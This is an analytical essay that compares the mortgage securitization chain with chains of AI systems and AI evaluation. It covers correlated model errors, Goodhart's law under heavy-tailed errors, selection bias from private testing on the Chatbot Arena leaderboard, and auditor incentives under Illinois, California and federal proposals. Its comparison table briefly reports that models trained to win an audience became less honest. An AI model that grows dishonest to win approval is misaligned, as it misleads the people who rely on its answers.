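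Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two large datasets that Kim and colleagues had used and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so the method can miss excess agreement when the models are similar. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, any mistake the models shared made the question look hard, and the method found almost no excess agreement. The excess agreement reappeared as they added other companies' models.

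The dispute matters less to someone relying on a chain, because the first model's error still gets through even if the question's difficulty explains why the second model misses it. A question that is hard for every model can make them all fail together, much as a fall in house prices can make many mortgages default together.

### When a single noisy proxy is safe

Shared errors do more damage when someone selects hard on the score that contains them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how much damage selection does when there is only one proxy. They write the measure as

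M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G among the cases with the highest M. The answer depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, selecting harder for a high score still helps. Suppose both have a mean of 0, and the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. Among cases with a score of 5, the goal averages 5/1.25, or 4. The correlation between score and goal weakens only slowly among the very best scores.

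Rare, very large errors can make strict selection fail even when scores correlate closely with quality. Suppose a system scores a million proposals perfectly, except that it adds 20 points to one in every 10,000 at random. The correlation between score and quality is 0.98, and the top 1 percent of proposals have an average quality of about 2.6. But almost all of the top 100 are there because of the added points, so their average quality is about zero, when it would have been about 4 without the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, selecting more strictly can make the outcome worse. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive.

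They assume for most of their results that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that when the goal and the error follow bell curves, harder selection still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so harder selection drives the goal to its minimum. Mortgage applications were somewhat similar, since a borrower with a low income had the most to gain from overstating it.

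A proxy can also do harm by leaving something out. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, but only happiness is easy to measure. Maximizing happiness uses up all the resources and leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. Neth uses the example to show that optimizing a proxy that omits something valuable can still be better than doing nothing.

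None of these results covers a chain, but extending the bell-curve example gives some idea of what is missing. Suppose three systems pass a score along, each adding an independent error with a variance of 0.25. A final score of 5 then corresponds to an average goal of 5/1.75, or 2.9, instead of 4. If all three make the same error, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the average falls to 5/3.25, or 1.5.

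One heavy-tailed error also makes the whole chain less safe, because it gives the final score a heavy tail even if the other errors are light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that an algorithm that changes its own surroundings, such as a video recommender that alters what people want to watch, may create heavy tails that did not appear in testing. The mortgage chain involved both several measures and people who deliberately exploited them, two problems that Majka and El-Mhamdi leave to future work.

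### Which parallels hold

In the table below, "shown" means researchers have observed the AI side of the comparison, at least in an experiment. "Plausible" means the mechanism is clear but there is little direct evidence, and "speculative" means even the mechanism is uncertain.

| Mortgage chain | AI systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Volume pay led loan officers to approve worse loans | Models trained to win an audience became less honest in most tests | Shown, in simulation |
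| Many pools lost money together | Different models often make the same mistakes | Shown |
| Default models failed when lenders changed their behaviour | Screening models fail when applicants write for them | Plausible |
| Loan officers stopped acting on unrecorded doubts | Reviewers stop acting on doubts about a good score | Plausible |
| Moderate errors at several stages produced large mispricing | Errors at several AI stages produce a large failure | Speculative |
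| Nobody could repeat a 2006 loan interview | Developers can store outputs and rerun tests | Difference shown |
| Soft information did not reach investors | A model can read and pass on long documents | Difference plausible |
| Correction took years | Failure and correction could both be faster | Difference speculative |
| Banks held $1.60 of capital per $100 of AAA bonds | Nothing fixes how much depends on a score | Difference clear, effect speculative |

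Logging is probably the biggest advantage AI systems have. Chen found that a grading program had misread long answers and understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Because the answers were on file, Chen could regrade them all for free. But a company further along the chain may not have access to stored answers, and they are less useful when nobody knows the right answer.

AI might also preserve information that the mortgage chain lost. In the earlier example, lender B skipped the $1,000 interview because buyers couldn't tell whether it had happened. A cheaper interview would not have changed that. But if B could send a full recording along with the loan, each buyer could have its own model examine it, and B would have a reason to do the interview properly. However, a recorded interview is no longer soft information. Borrowers would learn which answers the models rated highly,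 just as applicants can learn which letters do well.

Speed could help or hurt, depending on how soon mistakes become visible. If software fails as soon as someone runs it, a faster chain will reveal its mistakes sooner. But it may take a year to learn whether a new employee is any good, however quickly a model read the application, so a faster screening model makes more decisions before the first results arrive.

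The comparison is weakest on leverage. A bank's losses on its AAA bonds could threaten other firms, while an employer that hires the wrong person mostly loses a salary. An AI chain could have the same leverage if banks used its scores to set their capital. Otherwise, the closest equivalent may be the freedom a company gives a system because it scored well, such as permission to spend money or change software without review. No rule defines that freedom as a fixed multiple of anything, so the earlier calculation, in which three moderate errors made a loss 1,100 times as likely, does not carry over to AI.

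## Who measures AI models, who pays, and who relies on the result

A company that gives an AI system more freedom because of a good score is relying on whoever produced the score. The arrangement looks a lot like a mortgage securitization. A developer builds a model, someone else measures it, and customers, investors and regulators use the result because they can't easily test the model themselves. How similar the two are depends on who chooses the measurer, who pays it, and what a good result lets the developer do.

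The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now run by a company called Arena (formerly LMArena). A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model.

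Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also ranks players in sports and online games. Leaving ties aside, a model whose score is d points higher than its opponent's should win this share of their contests:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52.4 percent.

### The best of 27 versions

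Before releasing a model, a developer can enter it in Arena under an anonymous label and get the score privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted these private entries in a sample of contests from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. A developer could drop the versions that did badly without publishing their scores.

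The bias is the same as in ratings shopping, except that a developer submits several versions of a model to one leaderboard, whereas an issuer took one deal to several agencies.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

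LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise alone can inflate the published score when a developer can choose which score to publish. If the margins of about 21 points either way are 95 percent ranges, the standard error is a little over 10 points. On average, the better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

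More votes shrink this error. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. Extending the calculation above to 3,000 votes gives a roughly similar 14 points for the best of 50, because a margin of 21 points corresponds to about 1,000 votes and tripling the votes cuts the error by about 40 percent.

Singh and colleagues claim much larger gains, but their numbers are inconsistent. Their simulations show a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but only about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the 50-point gain requires about 27. LMArena complains that the amount of variation was arbitrary, and neither figure measures what Meta or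 anyone else gained.

LMArena's argument about new votes has a limit, though. Suppose the 27 versions' true appeal to Arena's voters has a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation. The best score will then be about 28 points above the average version's true score. As new votes arrive, that lead will shrink to about 14 points, but it won't disappear, because the voters do prefer that version.

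LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It benefits customers if they want the same things as Arena's voters. Otherwise, the developer has picked the version that suits the leaderboard, and more votes from the same kind of people won't reveal the problem.

Llama 4 was an extreme case. Rating agencies, despite their faults, rated the bonds that investors bought, but Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version that it had customized to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The Decoder reports that the version without this customization did significantly worse on Arena.

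### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

Developers with many entries also collect more of visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received less than a third combined.

To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is unrelated to live voting because it is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge.

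Singh and colleagues used ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes how models compare with each other in general, not whether training aimed at one test will improve results on the other by the same amount. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model answer Arena-style questions, but weaker evidence of how far it would move a model up the real leaderboard.

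Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which enters its models in Arena, and the study discloses this. LMArena says its rules on private testing have been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

This weakens the charge of favouritism more than the charge of bias. If every developer may publish its best score, the scores are still too high, and developers that can afford to build many versions gain the most.

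### What Arena changed

By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the model after its release. LMArena also kept a public list of the models it had retired.

A later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. Arena also now aims to show public models to voters at roughly equal rates, whereas the 2025 policy favoured models with high scores.

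Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither, and its April 2026 policy still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately. So Arena's changes remove most of the gain from luck and make it harder to swap one model for another, but a developer can still search for the version that voters like best.

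### Errors that nobody has to exploit

A leaderboard can also mislead even when no developer is trying to game it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the official list of retired models included only 47. Retiring old models is reasonable, since visitors prefer new ones. But the Bradley-Terry formula puts two models on the same scale by comparing their results against shared opponents, and this works badly if the kind of contest has changed over time.

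For example, suppose two identical models each beat a third model 60 percent of the time on everyday questions and 40 percent of the time on programming questions. Arena tests one in a year when 80 percent of questions are everyday ones, then retires it. It tests the other a year later, when 80 percent are about programming. The first wins 56 percent of its contests against the third model and the second wins 44 percent, so their scores differ by about 84 points, even though nobody has cheated or paid for anything.

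Arena says it reweights contests to keep scores unbiased no matter how often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for a model that appears rarely, but it can't supply votes on a model that no longer appears.

This error and the selection of winning versions need different remedies. Keeping some older models in the contests would improve the comparison above, but a developer could still test 27 versions and select the winner. Publishing all the private scores would help with the selection problem but not the comparison. Mortgage ratings had both problems too, because default models were outdated and rating agencies competed for fees.

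### Who pays for the measurements

Arena publicly ranks AI models, and in September 2025 it started selling evaluations to the developers of those models and to other companies. The Next Web reports that the business was earning $30 million a year by December and $100 million a year by June 2026. The company's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

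Arena's arrangement is closer to that of an accounting firm that audits a company and also sells it advice than to the issuer-pays model. Arena's customers buy a detailed analysis of how people respond to their models, and its published policy mentions no charge for a place on the leaderboard. The accounting firm might go easy on the audit to protect its advisory work, even though nobody pays it for a favourable opinion.

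Arena has less room to do this than Standard & Poor's had. S&P's committees could enlarge a CDO's AAA tranche on their own judgment, while a model's Arena score is determined by visitors' votes, and Arena has published the code that adds them up. Arena does set the rules, such as which versions qualify, how often voters see each model and when to retire a model.

Singh and colleagues' data ends before the paid service began, so it can't show whether payment has affected any of these rules. It does suggest that a measurer can become biased towards its biggest users without being paid. Singh and colleagues think some of the problems came from a series of design choices and concessions to large developers, made when Arena was still close to its academic origins.

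Arena also faces less competition than the rating agencies did. Its only direct rival, the startup Yupp, shut down in March 2026. A developer that dislikes its Arena score has no similar leaderboard to turn to, though it can still advertise other benchmarks that make its model look good.

Some evaluators don't depend on developers' fees. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, relies mainly on donations. But both need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, and the developer can refuse to give them access.

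### Illinois makes audits compulsory

No regulator lets a developer hold less capital because its model ranks first on a leaderboard, though customers may care about the ranking. The new AI laws rely on outside auditors rather than leaderboards.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law to require such audits, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law covers developers based on size, regardless of test results. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

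The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that neither side may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are close to what Bolton and colleagues wanted for rating agencies, and they have the same weakness, because the auditor still wants the developer to hire it again next year. If the audit requirement covers only five developers, an auditor that loses one of them as a client loses a fifth of its market.

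The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, but does not certify that a model is safe. A developer can pass more easily with a vague or undemanding framework than with one that promises a lot. Banks' own risk estimates under Basel II had a similar problem. However, the earlier text requires a developer to explain publicly any important change to its framework, so it would be difficult to lower the standard quietly.

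A good audit brings no permission or discount, because the developer doesn't need a licence. A bad one can lead to a penalty, though only the attorney general can sue. The earlier text caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Publicity may matter more than the fine. That text requires the developer to publish the auditor's report within 30 days, although it can redact trade secrets and security information. But the text doesn't stop the developer from informally sounding out several auditors before hiring one, as some issuers may now do with rating agencies.

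Few other states have gone as far. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but that negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

### California's voluntary version

In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related bills on the same day. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI systems. These organizations must have suitable expertise and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. A June version of the bill barred registered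 auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, describes two standards. A minimum standard would test whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced standard would test whether it went substantially further. Under the draft, meeting a standard would not be a state endorsement, and failing one would not by itself create liability. The final law puts a different agency in charge, so the draft is only a rough guide to it.

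The advanced standard is the part that most resembles a credit rating. It would give companies a grade to advertise, and they would presumably choose and pay the organization that awarded it. The grade could become valuable even if the state gave it no legal effect, because insurers or large customers could insist on it, much as pension funds set minimum ratings for the bonds their asset managers may buy.

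### When passing becomes a condition of release

The committee's analysis also describes two national proposals from June 2026. More would depend on the outside assessment under these proposals than under the state laws.

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | What follows from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Published report; possible fines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Presumably the company that wants an assessment | Voluntary; a claim it can show to customers |
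| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a list of licensed auditors | Results go to a federal centre, which can refer cases for enforcement |
| Anthropic's proposals | The developer, possibly with public or pooled money | Published review; authorities could block or reverse a release |

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year, and the federal centre could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence. The earlier Illinois text would let a developer comply through a federal scheme with equivalent audits, so a federal law like this could replace much of the auditing done under the Illinois text.

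Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that month that advanced models should have to pass outside tests, as aircraft do, and that authorities should be able to block those that fail. This would give the tests force, but it would also put far more pressure on the evaluators. Suppose a new model is expected to earn $500 million a month and an evaluation costs $5 million. The developer would lose 100 times the evaluator's fee from a month's delay, so it would have a strong reason to choose an evaluator that raises few objections.

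Illinois lets a developer pick its own auditor, which may do little harm while the audit has only small consequences. The arrangement would be a much weaker safeguard if the auditor's approval decided whether a model could go on sale. Bank capital rules made more depend on credit ratings in a similar way.

### Remedies that finance has already tried

The simplest remedy is to publish every result. If Arena disclosed that a model was the best of 27 versions, readers could discount its score, as investors could have discounted credit ratings given similar disclosure. But a developer can also search for the best version elsewhere. Arena sells a service that analyses how its voters respond to a model, so a company may be able to learn what those voters like without making a private entry on the public leaderboard.

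Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would also publish its own review of the developer's risk report and state whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. The developer could protect confidential information but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism. Before 2008, a rating agency's objections could stay hidden when a bank ended the contract. A right to publish would prevent this, provided the developer can't avoid hiring critical evaluators.

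Anthropic suggests funding evaluators through the government, or through a pool that several developers pay into, so that an evaluator would not depend on any one developer. Pooling solves the problem of dependence only if someone other than the developer also assigns the evaluator. If each developer still picks its own, a lenient evaluator will still get more work.

Congress came close to adopting assignment in finance in 2010, but reduced the Senate's plan to a study. None of the AI schemes in the table takes the choice away from the developer. Assignment would threaten fewer existing businesses in AI, because there are hardly any paid auditors yet. That may not last long after 2028.

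The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, calling the supply of AI auditors almost non-existent and saying auditors lacked common standards. Lawmakers will want new firms to fill the shortage. This could make audits more lenient, because the rating agencies that entered the market after 2008 made ratings more generous. A licence that the government can revoke would help, if the government can recognize a lenient audit.

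The same trade groups wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. When Congress tried to impose similar liability on rating agencies in 2010, the agencies refused to let issuers put their ratings in prospectuses, and the SEC gave way. AI auditors might also refuse to work under such liability. The earlier Illinois text defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. An auditing firm worth $20 million could pay for at most 2 percent of that damage. If no firm would accept the work, Illinois would have to either penalize developers that could not find an auditor or waive the liability.
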